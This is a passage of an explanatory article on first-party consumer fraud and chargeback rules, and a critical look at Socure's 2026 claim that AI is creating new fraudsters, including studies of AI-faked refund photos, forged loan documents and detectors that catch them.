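# Is AI creating new fraudsters? Socure's October 2026 research on consumer fraud

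## Kinds of consumer fraud and how businesses check identity

Banks and shops use "consumer fraud" to mean deception for money in everyday dealings, such as opening an account, paying by card, borrowing or asking for a refund. The term can also mean fraud against consumers, but here the business is usually the victim. In October 2026 Socure, a company that sells identity checks to banks, lenders and merchants, published research suggesting that AI is making this kind of fraud more widespread, and that the offenders use genuine identities that pass traditional checks.

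### Whose identity the offender uses

*Better Fraud Data. Better Defense*, the US Federal Reserve's guide to classifying payment fraud, illustrates each kind with an invented case. In one, Betsy orders goods online from a library computer, receives them, and then tells her bank that she never placed the order and that somebody must have stolen her details. This is first-party fraud, because she deceives a business for gain under her real identity.

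In third-party fraud, the fraudster uses another real person's identity without that person's consent. For example, Carl might find an old check of Frank's and use the account details on it to pay his own university tuition. Account takeover is a more extensive form, in which the thief gains control of an existing customer's account. Frank might, for instance, log in to Greg's online bank with Greg's password, wire the money out and change the password.

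A synthetic identity is an invented person assembled from real and made-up details. For example, an offender might open a deposit account with stolen and fabricated information, wire a large deposit abroad and never touch the account again. Some people who invent an identity intend to pay their bills. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* includes "fraud for living", where somebody who cannot get a job, a flat or a bank account under their own details makes up new ones.

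Sources define these kinds of fraud differently. The Federal Reserve's guide groups Fred with Betsy because he is the authorised user of the account he opened, and it includes an embezzling company treasurer in the same group. But *The Art of Assessing Customer Intent*, a Federal Reserve article from August 2026, treats "authorized party fraud" as roughly a synonym for first-party fraud and describes the offenders as account holders using their real identities. Socure also uses a stricter definition. Its head of product, Ori Snir, says in American Banker's *When customers go rogue, new AI models try to catch them* that the company applies the first-party label only when the identity is real, not fabricated or stolen. The stricter definition is better for asking whether ordinary people have started to cheat, because one professional can be behind fifty accounts like Fred's.

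"Friendly fraud" is an even looser term, covering any customer who disputes a genuine charge, lying or not. Gibson (2024), in *Sellers beware*, an article for the card network Mastercard, lists a forgotten purchase, a charge under an unfamiliar company name and a child's use of a parent's card, as well as customers who want something for free. Mastercard's *What is first-party fraud, and why is it so hard to tackle?* (2024) uses "first-party fraud" just as broadly, to cover customers who dispute legitimate transactions "purposely or accidentally". It cites research in which 48% of consumers had disputed at least one charge that they later realised was legitimate. People have some reason to call their own disputes mistakes, but many surely were mistakes, and a card-industry figure for first-party fraud may well include them.

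### What first-party fraud looks like

Where the customer knows the claim is false, the common forms are these:

- False disputes, like Betsy's. In a newer variant that the Federal Reserve describes, the customer sends money to himself or an accomplice and then tells the bank that a scammer tricked him into it.
- False claims of non-delivery or damage. The parcel came, in good order, and the customer tells the shop or the bank otherwise.
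- Return and promotion abuse, such as sending back a worn dress as new, or opening several accounts to collect a new-customer discount several times.
- False statements on applications: an invented employer, an inflated income.
- Borrowing with no intention to repay. This can be as quick as one instalment purchase. It can also be slow, as in a "bust-out", where the customer uses a credit line normally, builds a record of repayment, then spends up to the limit and stops paying.

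The Federal Reserve also lists forms aimed specifically at banks, such as depositing the same check twice through different channels and knowingly letting criminals move money through one's account (being a "money mule"). Analysts at the research firm Datos Insights, whom American Banker interviewed, classify consumer fraud by timing. In account-level fraud, the person is already dishonest when opening the account, while in transaction-level fraud, an existing cardholder denies a charge he knows is his. A bank has a chance to stop account-level fraud when the person applies, but a customer who falsely disputes a purchase may have opened the account years earlier in good faith.

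### From purchase to chargeback

Suppose a customer in the United States buys a $200 coat online with a credit card. The payment involves her bank (the card's issuer), the shop's bank (the acquirer) and a card network such as Visa, whose rules bind both banks. The issuer approves the payment, the money reaches the shop through the acquirer, and the shop sends the coat.

Some weeks later she files a dispute, telling the issuer that she never bought the coat. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives her 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge to do this. The issuer must acknowledge her notice within 30 days and settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. In the meantime she does not have to pay the $200, and the issuer may not report her as delinquent for withholding it. If she says instead that the coat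 never came, she does not have to contact the shop first.

The issuer decides whether her claim has merit and must investigate reasonably before rejecting it. It may compare the purchase with her earlier ones, check where the coat was sent and ask her for a signed statement. It cannot require her to sign under penalty of perjury or reject the claim simply because she will not file a police report. Once the time limit has passed, the issuer cannot take back a credit it has given her, even if proof later emerges that she was wrong. These rules exist to protect honest victims, who often cannot prove that they did not do something, but they also apply to people who lie.

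Debit cards fall under a different rule, which is in some ways better for the customer. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains that the bank must prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment. If the bank needs more than ten business days to investigate, it must normally put the money back in the customer's account while it continues. It then has up to 45 days in total, or 90 for a point-of-sale debit card purchase.

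If the issuer sides with the coat-buyer, it sends the transaction back to the acquirer, which deducts the $200 from the shop's account. This reversal is called a chargeback. Visa officially calls it a "dispute" as well, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*, but most merchants keep the older word. The shop can accept the chargeback or contest it. Visa's June 2024 merchant guidelines list the evidence that counts against a claim of unauthorised use online. The shop might show that the coat went to an address matching the bank's records, or that at least three details of the order, such as the login, device, email address and phone number, also appeared in a purchase that the customer did not dispute.

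The issuer then shows the customer this evidence. If she maintains her claim, the issuer can pass on her explanation and pursue it. If the two banks still disagree, Visa makes the final decision on which one bears the loss.

The shop usually bears the loss. If it cannot rebut the claim or misses a deadline, it loses both the coat and the $200, and Jeff Hallenbeck of the fraud-detection firm Forter told Gibson that fees and staff time can bring the total to more than twice the price. If the shop's account is empty, the acquirer pays. The loss generally stays with the issuer when the shop used Visa Secure, an extra step at checkout in which the cardholder proves to her bank that she is the one paying, because Visa then protects the shop from fraud-related disputes. This protection covers claims of unauthorised use, but not a customer's claim that the coat never arrived.

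### Checks at account opening

Shops can do little to check a buyer's identity. Visa, for example, generally forbids merchants to require identification as a condition of accepting a card. Most identity verification, which checks that a person exists and is who they say they are, happens earlier, when someone opens an account with a bank, lender or payment app. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require U.S. banks to collect at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number. Banks can then verify this information in several ways.

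The bank matches personal details by comparing what the applicant typed with the records of a credit bureau or a public database, a method that the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) expressly allows. For a document and selfie check, the applicant photographs a passport or driving licence and then her own face, and software checks whether the document is genuine and the two faces match. A device check examines the operating system, browser and internet address of the phone or computer used to apply, and whether the same machine has been used to open other accounts. Contact data (the email address, phone number and postal address) can show whether the applicant has a history under that name or whether all the details are new, though many honest people have a new phone number.

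These methods work against Carl and Fred because both are pretending to be someone else. Betsy would very likely pass because she is applying under her own name, with her own face and phone.

### Intent, and the trouble with counting

Betsy's call to her bank would sound the same if she had honestly forgotten the order. Either way, a real customer with a real account says she does not recognise a purchase she made. Neither the bank nor the shop has a record of whether she remembers it.

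Loans raise the same difficulty, because the lender sees missed instalments whether a borrower lost her job or never meant to pay. Snir told American Banker that even a bounced bank payment could have "100 different reasons", including a mistyped account number.

Intent also changes over time. In an October 2023 report, Socure describes customers who open an account honestly and turn to fraud after losing a job, and it calls measuring intent "nothing more than a guessing game". Socure prefers to define first-party fraud by deceit that a business can verify. A false claim, for example, means falsely disputing a transaction "that can be proven to have taken place". But this proof shows only that the customer is wrong, and the customer may have forgotten the transaction. Socure's definition also requires that the person acted "knowingly and deceitfully", so a business still has to judge intent.

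In practice, businesses wait for repetition. Gibson tells of a gourmet food company that refunded customers who blamed a card thief, until it noticed the same people repeatedly making the same claim. *First-Party Fraud and the Intent Gap*, by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which also sells fraud checks, likewise says that intent becomes clearer once the activity forms a pattern. Losses build up while a business waits, but if it acts early it will treat some honest customers as cheats. Repetition also cannot identify a first offence, because someone who has cheated once looks the same in the records as someone who made one mistake. This matters a good deal for any claim about new offenders.

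So counts of first-party fraud are poor. A survey for Ethoca, a Mastercard business, reported by PaymentsJournal, asked respondents to estimate deliberate fraud and honest confusion separately. Banks put first-party fraud at 10% of their chargebacks, and US merchants put it at 23%. Each side has a motive for its estimate, since merchants usually pay for chargebacks and banks want to keep their customers. Other figures measure different things. Mastercard's figure of one in five for 2025 is a share of disputes and includes confusion, while LexisNexis Risk Solutions' 38.3% for the same year is a share of the fraud that businesses classified and reported. Raw totals are an even weaker measure of dishonesty. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, or roughly 5% more a year (Visa, 2026), but that total includes thefts, merchants' errors and customers' lies, and Visa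 does not compare the increase with the growth in card payments.

Companies' internal labels differ as well. When Socure surveyed its customers in 2023, 66% of respondents recorded first-party fraud as a fraud loss, and the rest recorded it as a credit loss, alongside ordinary bad debts. Socure also estimated that 30% of the cases its customers had labelled as third-party fraud were really first-party fraud, in which the account holder falsely denied opening the account. The estimate dates from the month Socure launched a product against first-party fraud, and should carry a wide margin of error. But if it is even roughly right, relabelling alone could produce a dramatic rise in recorded first-party fraud. For example, if a lender has 1,000 cases labelled as third-party fraud and 200 as first-party, relabelling 300 of the third-party cases would raise its first-party count from 200 to 500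 with no increase in the number of dishonest customers.

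## What Socure reported in October 2026

Singal (2026) reported Socure's research in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, published on 20 October 2026 by Biometric Update, a trade news site for the biometrics industry. The headline attributes the claim to Socure. According to the article's one-sentence summary, the research "suggests AI is expanding consumer fraud", with offenders targeting more businesses and using genuine identities to evade traditional checks.

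The headline and summary describe a rise in offenders but give no figures, so a 1% rise and a doubling would both fit. They also omit the title of Socure's own publication, the number of people or accounts studied, the period covered, the definition of fraud, and whether the material came from a survey or from business records.

The headline also goes further than the summary, because only the headline mentions new fraudsters. Fraud can expand because honest people start to cheat or because the same people cheat more often. The headline's claim is also only a "may be", and "not just" implies that AI also helps people who were already committing fraud.

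### Whose identities are "genuine"

A thief who applies for a loan under a stolen name also uses a real person's identity, and he may pass the lender's checks if his details are good enough. The kind of fraud the research is about therefore depends on what "genuine" means, and Singal's summary does not define it.

Socure's usage elsewhere points to the offender's own identity. Two months before the October coverage, Emma Griffin (2026), a product marketing lead at Socure, defined first-party fraud in *First-Party Fraud Consortium* as a real person using "their own genuine identity" to deceive a business. She contrasts this with third-party fraud, which she uses to cover both stolen and synthetic identities. By this definition, a stolen identity is not genuine, even though it belongs to a real person. In a 2025 release carried in Finextra's *Socure bids to stop first party fraud with identity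 manipulation risk score*, Socure likewise distinguishes "stolen or synthetic identities" from people who exploit "their real, verified credentials".

First-party fraud is very probably the main subject of the October research, but the summary's wording does not rule out that some of the genuine identities were stolen. There is some evidence for this broader reading. Socure's *Fraudsters are Changing the Playbook* (2026), published seven months earlier, dealt with fraudsters who use stolen and synthetic identities, and the October research may have drawn on some of the same cases.

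An applicant using a genuine identity can also give unfamiliar contact details, so "genuine" may not describe everything on the application form. According to Socure's *First Party Fraud Report 2023*, people who commit first-party fraud on new accounts often give a newly created email address, postal address or phone number, probably to avoid debt collectors.

Socure could confirm that an identity is real by matching it to official records. It is harder to confirm that the applicant owns the identity, because a thief can enter the same name and number as the owner. If Socure counted identities that passed its checks and were later linked to losses, then it partly inferred that the offenders used their own identities.

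### Whether more people are offending

To show that more people commit fraud, Socure would need to count them at two dates using the same definition. It had asked the public about fraud at least twice before. In October 2023, 35% of the Americans it surveyed admitted to some form of first-party fraud. The most common form was requesting an undeserved refund on an online purchase, which 22% admitted. The overall figure was 34% in a December 2024 survey, according to the company's release in SalesTechStar, *Economic Pressure Drove Widespread First-Party Fraud Over the 2024 Holiday Shopping Season*. ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, so neither survey shows how common cheating was before people had such tools. But the surveys show no rise during a year in which the tools spread quickly.

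Socure did publish its method for the second survey. According to its *Holiday First-Party Fraud Trends*, Method Research prepared an online questionnaire, and PureSpectrum distributed it between 6 and 13 December 2024 to 2,000 US adults who had bought something in the previous six months. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on a figure of 34% would be about two percentage points, so the one-point fall from 2023 could be due to chance. The release's phrase "a third of all Americans" slightly overstates the finding, since the survey covered only adults who had recently bought something.

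The definitions differ as well. Socure's account of the 2023 survey keeps the requirement that the person act "knowingly and deceitfully". The 2024 report describes first-party fraud as "exploiting systems", such as return and refund policies, for gain. Someone who makes full use of a generous returns policy might fit only the second description. The comparison between the two surveys is therefore rough, but it is still the best public baseline Socure has provided for the claim that more people are cheating.

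The 2024 question seems to have covered a person's whole life, because the release adds that 59% of the activity took place in the last year. Repeating the question would be useful because the share rises when people admit to fraud for the first time, but not when those who already admitted to it commit fraud more often. If Socure had asked again in 2026 and found 40%, the extra six points would be people who had newly offended or had become more willing to admit it. Singal's headline and summary contain no such figure.

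Socure may have used business records instead of a survey. If so, it counted cases that companies had labelled as fraud, and that count can rise when companies change how they label cases, even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

### Whether each offender is targeting more businesses

The summary's phrase "targeting more businesses" could mean that each offender is defrauding more companies than before, or that offenders as a group have reached companies that previously had little trouble. For example, ten businesses are defrauded whether one person cheats all of them or ten people cheat one each. If the phrase means that each offender is defrauding more companies, the finding is about how much fraud a person commits, and it could be true even if the number of offenders had stayed the same.

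Socure's records are a more natural source than a survey for counting how many companies a person has cheated, because Socure can see the same identity at several of its clients. Few survey respondents would remember the number or answer frankly. Since 2023, Socure has also run a consortium in which companies pool information about repeat offenders.

But the number of businesses that Socure can see changes over time. Suppose a man cheats ten lenders every year, and Socure sees three victims because three of the lenders are its clients. If two more of the ten sign up, it sees five the following year, although his behaviour hasn't changed. The company is growing fast: Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, lists an April 2026 Socure post whose title announces 62% annual growth in recurring revenue. Revenue can also grow because existing clients buy more, so this figure doesn't show how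 many companies joined. To show that offenders had spread out, Socure would need to count only companies that were clients throughout the period, or otherwise correct for new ones. Singal's summary does not mention any such correction.

### How AI comes into the argument

Socure could have linked AI to fraud in several ways, some much stronger than others. It might have observed offenders using AI, for instance by finding AI-generated receipts attached to refund claims, or asked people whether they had used a chatbot to prepare a false claim. It might have noticed that fraud rose as AI tools spread, which is weaker evidence because prices, household debts and refund policies were changing too. Or it might have found a change in its data and offered AI as a plausible explanation.

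Singal's summary does not indicate which of these Socure did. "Suggests" and "may be" sound more like timing and interpretation than observation, though a careful writer might use the same words about a survey. Socure's March report gives some idea of how the company reasons. Socure measured how rarely fraudsters now share an email address or postal address across applications, and attributed the change to AI's ability to produce clean identities quickly. The explanation is reasonable, but Socure measured contact details, not the tools fraudsters used.

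AI use would be even harder to observe directly in first-party fraud. A customer doesn't need AI to falsely tell her bank that a coat never arrived, and if she did use a chatbot to word the complaint, the bank would receive only the finished text. A survey that asked offenders about their use of AI would therefore be more informative than a large file of disputes, despite the weaknesses of self-report. Even then, an offender who had used AI might have cheated without it, so Socure would need evidence of what these people would otherwise have done to call AI the cause of new offending.

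### Socure's business and its interest in the finding

Socure sells software that estimates whether a person is real and whether they are likely to commit fraud. Its founder and chief executive, Johnny Ayers, says in an interview in McKinsey's *A question of identity* that Socure calculates about 30,000 variables from the elements of each identity and compares identities with a large network of known good and bad ones. A 2025 Socure release lists Capital One, Citi, Uber, Robinhood, DraftKings and the State of California among its clients.

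Several of Socure's products deal specifically with first-party fraud. The first was the consortium in 2023, followed by the Identity Manipulation Risk Score in 2025. The company also sells a Dispute Abuse Score, which is meant to identify customers who make false disputes. An analyst at Datos Insights named nine other vendors with models for first-party fraud to American Banker, including Experian and LexisNexis, and described such products as "pretty new". Because the market is young, sellers still have to persuade many buyers that the problem is large enough to pay for.

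The October research came out at a good time for Socure. On 27 August 2026, the company reached a valuation of $5.2 billion in a funding round that also paid for its purchase of Fravity, which automates fraud and compliance work, according to PYMNTS's *Socure Acquires Fraud Fighter Fravity as Valuation Hits $5.2 Billion* (2026). Four days before the article on new fraudsters, *Socure Q3 growth reflects shifts in identity verification market* (Singal, 2026) linked the company's growth that quarter partly to AI fraud.

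All three October claims would help Socure sell its products. If more people are cheating, more businesses need protection. If each offender moves between companies, a business cannot see the pattern alone and has a reason to join a consortium. If offenders use genuine identities, a business that already pays for ordinary identity checks needs an additional product. That last claim is a little awkward for Socure because it sells ordinary identity checks, but it sells the additional product as well.

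Socure has overstated its survey results before. Its 2025 release cited a survey in which 49% of the people who had cheated in this way in 2024 said they did it because nobody had stopped them the year before. The release described this as "proving that repeat abuse is a growing problem", but to prove growth, Socure would have needed to ask the same question in an earlier year and get a lower figure. The company's estimate of the total cost is also suspiciously steady. It called first-party fraud "a $100 billion problem" in its account of the 2023 survey and put the cost at "over $100 billion annually" in 2025. An estimate that round is probably too crude to show the kind of growth the October research describes.

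Socure's description of the typical offender also varies. The 2025 release stressed repeat offenders, whereas the October headline is about new ones. Mike Cook, Socure's head of fraud insights, wrote in an opinion piece for the news site CyberScoop that fraud is "no longer a series of isolated acts" and called it a coordinated global enterprise. Each account is a reason to buy from Socure, and all of them can be true, because organised gangs and dishonest shoppers commit different frauds. But someone who read only one would get a very different idea of who is responsible than someone who read another.

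None of this refutes the October research. Socure sees applications to banks, payment apps, betting companies and public agencies, so it could notice an offender moving between industries before any one of those organizations did. It also has a commercial reason to keep its data accurate, since a bank can compare Socure's scores with its own losses and leave if the scores are poor. A bank cannot check a claim about consumers in general this way. Some clients also have a financial interest in Socure. The Paypers' *Socure launches first party fraud solution and consortium* lists its investors as including Synchrony, MVB Bank and the investment arms of Citi, Wells Fargo and Capital One.

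A commercial interest is more likely to affect which results a company publicises, how broadly it defines fraud and which explanation it emphasises than to lead it to falsify records. Outsiders could check much of this if they had the definition of fraud, the dates, the number of identities and businesses at each date, and the evidence that offenders had used AI.

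## How AI reduces the skill and effort a false claim takes

A customer who falsely says her coat never arrived needs only one sentence, so AI saves her almost no effort. If she says it arrived torn, the shop may ask for a photograph, and she must either tear the coat or fake the picture. A borrower who invents a higher salary may need payslips to match. Generative AI, which produces text, images and documents on request, helps most with claims like these, where the business wants evidence that the customer doesn't have.

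### When a false claim pays

Suppose a dishonest customer cares only about money. A false claim is then worth making if

s × G > c + d × L

where s is the chance that the claim succeeds, G is the gain, c is the cost of the time and skill it takes, d is the chance of being caught, and L is the penalty, such as a fine or a closed account. The left side is what the customer can expect to gain on average, and the right side is what she can expect to lose. If the shop refuses her claim without accusing her of fraud, she loses only c.

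As an illustration, a false claim for $120 with a 50% chance of success has an expected gain of $60. A 10% chance of being caught and losing $200 reduces that gain to $40, so the claim is worth making only if the evidence takes less than $40 worth of time and skill to produce. If the evidence takes $50 worth, the customer can expect to lose $10, but if AI cuts that to $10, the customer can expect to gain $30.

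AI could also raise s, the chance of success, if a better picture convinces more shops. Shops can lower s by checking claims more closely. If they cut it to 20%, the expected gain falls to $24, and the claim is not worth making even at $10 of effort.

A person has to learn how to fake a convincing picture once, and then make a picture for each claim. Suppose learning costs $100 and each picture costs $5. Someone who cheats once spends $105, while someone who makes twenty claims spends $10 on each, so only the repeat offender has a reason to bother. If AI cuts the cost of learning to $5, the one-time cheat also spends $10, but the repeat offender's cost only falls to $5.25 per claim. On these assumptions, AI helps beginners far more than practised cheats, so it could produce new offenders. The example can't show how many beginners would take the opportunity, because it leaves out whether a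 person is willing to cheat at all.

### Faked photographs of damage

The most detailed account of how people use AI in refund claims comes from China. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 29 people who had dealt with refund fraud. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for online shopping platforms, including one who had worked for both. Chinese platforms often allow "refund-only" claims, in which the customer gets the money back and keeps the goods, so a photograph may be the only evidence anybody sees.

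The interviewees described fake pictures of mould on durians, cracks along the edges of shoes and a phone case snapped in two. Such pictures used to require some skill with editing software. One merchant said that with AI tools "everyone can just give an instruction", so more people get involved.

Some customers still damage goods on purpose to get a refund. Interviewees described buyers who ripped holes in clothes or broke mirrors. Faking the damage instead leaves the buyer with both the refund and an intact product to use or sell.

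A man in Hunan province used AI to make pictures of rotten and mouldy durians, an expensive fruit, then claimed refunds and resold the good fruit, according to Xiao (肖, 2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily. He did this on more than 100 orders worth over 16,000 yuan, or roughly 160 yuan each, before a court in Hengshan County convicted him of fraud. A single false claim for 160 yuan would probably never have reached a court, so someone who cheats once or twice may reasonably expect a very small penalty.

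The practice has also appeared in the United States. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a customer of a Los Angeles pizzeria demanded a full refund with an AI-generated photograph of a burnt pizza, but the owner realized it was fake. Insurers face the same risk with pictures of damaged cars and homes. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) warns that the image models insurers use to spot suspicious claims can also fabricate the damage, though this warning doesn't measure how often that happens.

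These cases show that people use AI to fake damage and that some of them get paid, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Reporters mostly hear about fakes that somebody caught, and Zhang and colleagues sought out people with experience of refund fraud. Merchants may also have mistaken some honest photographs of bad fruit for AI fakes. Several interviewees admitted that they often could not tell the difference, and a merchant who loses money on every refund has a motive to suspect the customer.

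### The story and the follow-up questions

The customer also has to explain what went wrong. A chatbot can word the complaint well, but most people could already write a short one, and some claims hardly need one. A fruit seller told Zhang and colleagues that one sentence from the customer could be enough to make the platform step in.

AI matters more when a false claim needs supporting records. One platform worker described customers who forged chat messages that showed the merchant agreeing to a refund. Kathleen Peters of the credit-data company Experian told Fortune (2026) that fraudsters can now create more convincing scams with less expertise. She was talking about fraudsters in general, including those who clone websites or run romance scams, so her remark only partly applies to a shopper making a false complaint.

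Cheats found it harder to meet requests for more evidence. Merchants who suspected a picture was fake asked for photographs from other angles or a video, because image generators struggled to show the same damage consistently from several sides. One platform worker said that customers who had faked a picture "usually cannot fabricate" the extra ones. Other customers said they had already thrown the item away, or refused a return or exchange and insisted on money. This works as a rough test, but an honest customer may also have thrown out mouldy fruit or have no patience for filming it. The test also depends on a weakness in the image generators these workers had encountered, which newer ones may not share.

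A customer can also ask a chatbot what to say next. Inscribe, which sells fraud detection, claims in *2026 fraud trends* that language models now coach fraudsters on which details to give in an application and how to use the account afterwards. Inscribe gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because chatbots are good at explaining unfamiliar procedures.

Often nobody asks follow-up questions. A platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that the platform approved refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) more or less automatically and treated them as an internal loss. The fruit seller earned about one yuan per order and could not afford to investigate a complaint. Other merchants paid because a bad review would cost them more than the refund.

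A merchant who spots a fake may still lose the dispute. Xiao describes a clothing seller who agreed to a refund if the customer cut up the garment. In the customer's photograph, the cut had a suspiciously neat zigzag edge, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. When the seller listed these problems, the customer dropped the request. The next day the customer applied again and asked the platform to intervene, and the platform paid her over the seller's objection.

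In such cases the chance of success, s, is high because of the platform's policy, and a crude fake works as well as a good one. AI probably helps most with claims large enough for somebody to look at the picture but too small for anybody to inspect the goods.

### Repeating the claim

A customer can reuse a good fake. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that the same doctored photograph had turned up in claims against four shops at once. Reusing a picture means less work per claim, but it is risky because merchants compare suspicious photographs in group chats and some platform workers search for earlier copies online.

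AI makes this risk easy to avoid, because the customer can make a new picture for every shop with little effort, and a search for copies will find no match. She still leaves other traces, since a person who cheats under her real name usually gives the same name and delivery address each time.

The Chinese evidence applies only partly to the United States. Chinese shoppers mostly pay the platform by debit or mobile wallet, so they take disputes to the platform rather than a card issuer. An American who disputes a card payment as unauthorised doesn't need to supply a picture. But Zhang and colleagues note that Amazon and other global retailers have started to offer refunds without returns to save money, which exposes them to the same kind of fake picture.

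### Forged income documents

Lenders usually ask for more evidence than shops do. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether experienced reviewers notice when AI has altered such evidence. They started with 47 genuine documents belonging to one of the researchers, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms from 12 institutions. AI agents then produced 134 forged files by replacing his name, address and account numbers with those of three fictitious applicants, keeping the original layout and fonts.

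The researchers used the freelance site Upwork to hire three people with experience as underwriters or loan processors. They gave each reviewer one applicant's files to review as usual, including for authenticity, without saying that the files were forged. The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked 115 of the files as clear. In just 14 cases (10.6%), a reviewer pointed to something that the forgery had actually changed.

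All 14 involved mismatched numbers, such as two different account numbers in one bank statement, and none came from the look of the page. Reviewers also complained about odd shading or cropped transactions, but the genuine documents had the same features.

About three-quarters of the forged files reviewed contained a number that conflicted with another in the same file or a different one. The researchers knowingly left these errors in. Reviewers caught 9 of the 23 files with an internal contradiction, but 5 of the 78 that conflicted only with another file. They caught none of the 31 files without a contradiction.

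This study is too small for its 10.6% to be taken as the detection rate of lenders in general. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for checking more than 40 files each, which gave them little incentive to be thorough. They saw no unaltered files, so the study does not measure how often they would wrongly suspect an honest applicant. The researchers list an affiliation with Scam.ai, although they note in the paper that some of them are independent.

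The test also fits identity fraud better than first-party fraud. The AI agents changed the applicant's identity but none of the amounts. A borrower who exaggerates his salary does the reverse, so his name and account numbers would match everywhere, removing the only clues that these reviewers used successfully. But he would have to make his payslips agree with his tax forms and bank deposits, and a careful reviewer might notice if they didn't. The study didn't measure how often reviewers would notice, because it included no such files.

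Forging identity documents seems harder. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested several families of publicly available image models and found that they could imitate a document's general look but not its structural and forensic details. It concludes that people may be overestimating the risk. This should reassure a bank worried about impostors, but it is less relevant to first-party fraud, where the applicant already has a genuine passport.

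### What businesses say they fear

In April 2026, Experian and the polling firm HarrisX surveyed more than 200 US businesses about AI-related fraud. Experian (2026) reported in August that 51% named AI-assisted first-party fraud as a concern. Only AI-generated phishing, the use of fake messages to steal information, ranked higher, at 53%. Document forgery followed at 45%.

Banks' concern about AI-assisted fraud doesn't show how often it happens, because a bank can worry after catching a hundred customers doing it or after its managers have read about it. Experian's *Navigating fraud, AI and the future of digital trust* (2026), the full report on the survey, presents the figures as areas of "fraud risk" and does not count cases. Respondents could also answer that they were "not seeing an impact", as 10% of retail banks did, so some of those who named first-party fraud may have had actual cases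 in mind, but the survey results don't show which ones.

Concern was highest among retail banks, at 70%, and lowest among retailers with both physical and online shops, at 47%. This is a little surprising, since most documented cases of AI-made evidence involve shops. But if the sample was split evenly across the seven industries in the table, each had only about 30 businesses, so the gap could be partly chance.

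The survey also found that 60% of businesses had higher fraud losses than in previous years. That figure covers every kind of fraud, with or without AI, so it is weak evidence about dishonest customers. Experian also sells fraud prevention and, like Socure, benefits when businesses take the threat seriously.

### Detecting fabricated evidence

AI also helps the companies that receive these claims. In the same survey, 80% of businesses said they used machine learning or generative AI against fraud. If these tools catch enough fakes, a false claim may no longer be worth making, however little effort it takes.

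Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, studied the kinds of pictures people submit in everyday disputes, such as spoiled food, damaged cars, torn clothes and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs and had each of six image generators produce a counterpart to every photograph. They then showed 20 pictures, half of them real, to each of 136 adults without forensic training.

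The participants were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did well against the two weakest generators but caught only 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes from the two strongest, no better than guessing. They also called 35.8% of the real photographs fake. They made this mistake most often with receipts, rejecting 51.3% of the real ones, often because they took the creases and warping of ordinary thermal paper as signs of AI. Looking longer did not help, and the slowest answers were the least accurate.

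A shop that relied this heavily on its staff to spot fakes by eye would wrongly accuse many honest customers. Merchants have an advantage over these participants because they know their own products. The clothes seller noticed a missing bow that a stranger would not have known to look for. But the participants also had an advantage, because the researchers had warned them that some of the pictures might be fake.

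Tan and colleagues gave the same task to four general-purpose AI models that were current around the end of 2025. The models never called a real photograph fake in 800 judgements, but they caught only 44% of the fakes on average, and 5.9% of those from the hardest generator. They are therefore unlikely to flag honest customers, but would do little to stop a dishonest one with a good image generator. The best of three specialised detectors caught only 9.2% of the fakes. One of the three dated from 2020, so these results are better evidence about old detectors than about those a company could buy now.

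People and AI models tended to make different mistakes, so combining them should catch more fakes than either alone. But both groups were wrong on 15.2% of the images.

Newer detectors do better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy on images from a recent generator that makes older detectors less reliable, but its detector averaged 78.7 on tests with altered documents.

Documents are difficult for other detectors too. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared six detectors on AI-made versions of 545 photographed documents, including receipts and tickets, and 545 ordinary photographs. With each detector set to accept 95% of the real images, the best one caught 73% of the fake photographs but only 59% of the fake documents. Pages have large blank areas where AI leaves few traces, and most detectors were trained on ordinary photographs. Training them on documents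 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

A detector that accepts 95% of real images can still flag more honest customers than fraudsters, because most customers are honest. Suppose a company receives 1,000 photographed receipts, 20 of them fake. A detector with these rates would catch about 12 of the fakes but also flag 49 honest customers, so about four in five flagged receipts would be real. Even a detector that was right 95.77% of the time on both real and fake images would flag about 41 honest customers along with 19 fakes. A company can use such a detector to decide which claims a person should review, but it would be unwise to refuse refunds on that basis alone.

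Another approach is to mark genuine documents in advance. A bank could embed an invisible pattern in its statements so that software can later find any altered part. *VeriOrigin* (2026) tests such a system on 100 document pages, where the altered area typically covered less than 1% of the page. On clean files the system scored 0.955 out of 1 on F1, a measure that rewards finding the altered area and penalises marking anything else. The score fell to 0.319 after light JPEG compression, an ordinary way to shrink image files, and to 0.139 after stronger compression.

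This is a serious problem in practice because platforms routinely compress the pictures that customers upload. A lawyer quoted by Xiao says compression can destroy a file's original data, which is one reason merchants struggle to prove that a picture is AI-made. Marking in advance also works only for documents from an issuer who takes part, so it cannot cover photographs that customers take themselves, such as a picture of a pizza.

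Image generators could mark their own output instead, but Tan and colleagues point out that some don't, that people can run some generators on their own computers without marking, and that marks can be removed.

Businesses can avoid much of this difficulty by checking something other than the picture. A lender can ask the employer or the bank to confirm the figures, and Ren and colleagues recommend testing such independent checks alongside human review. A shop can ask for the torn coat back. A customer who faked the photograph would then have to tear the coat, but the shop has to pay for postage and honest customers wait longer for their money.

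## Why people who had not cheated might start

A customer who can make a convincing fake picture of a torn coat may still decide not to send it to the shop, because she would have to see herself as dishonest and other people might find out. If AI only makes false claims easier, most of the people who start cheating will be those who were already willing to lie. Others would start only if AI also made lying feel less like lying, and psychologists have tested whether it can.

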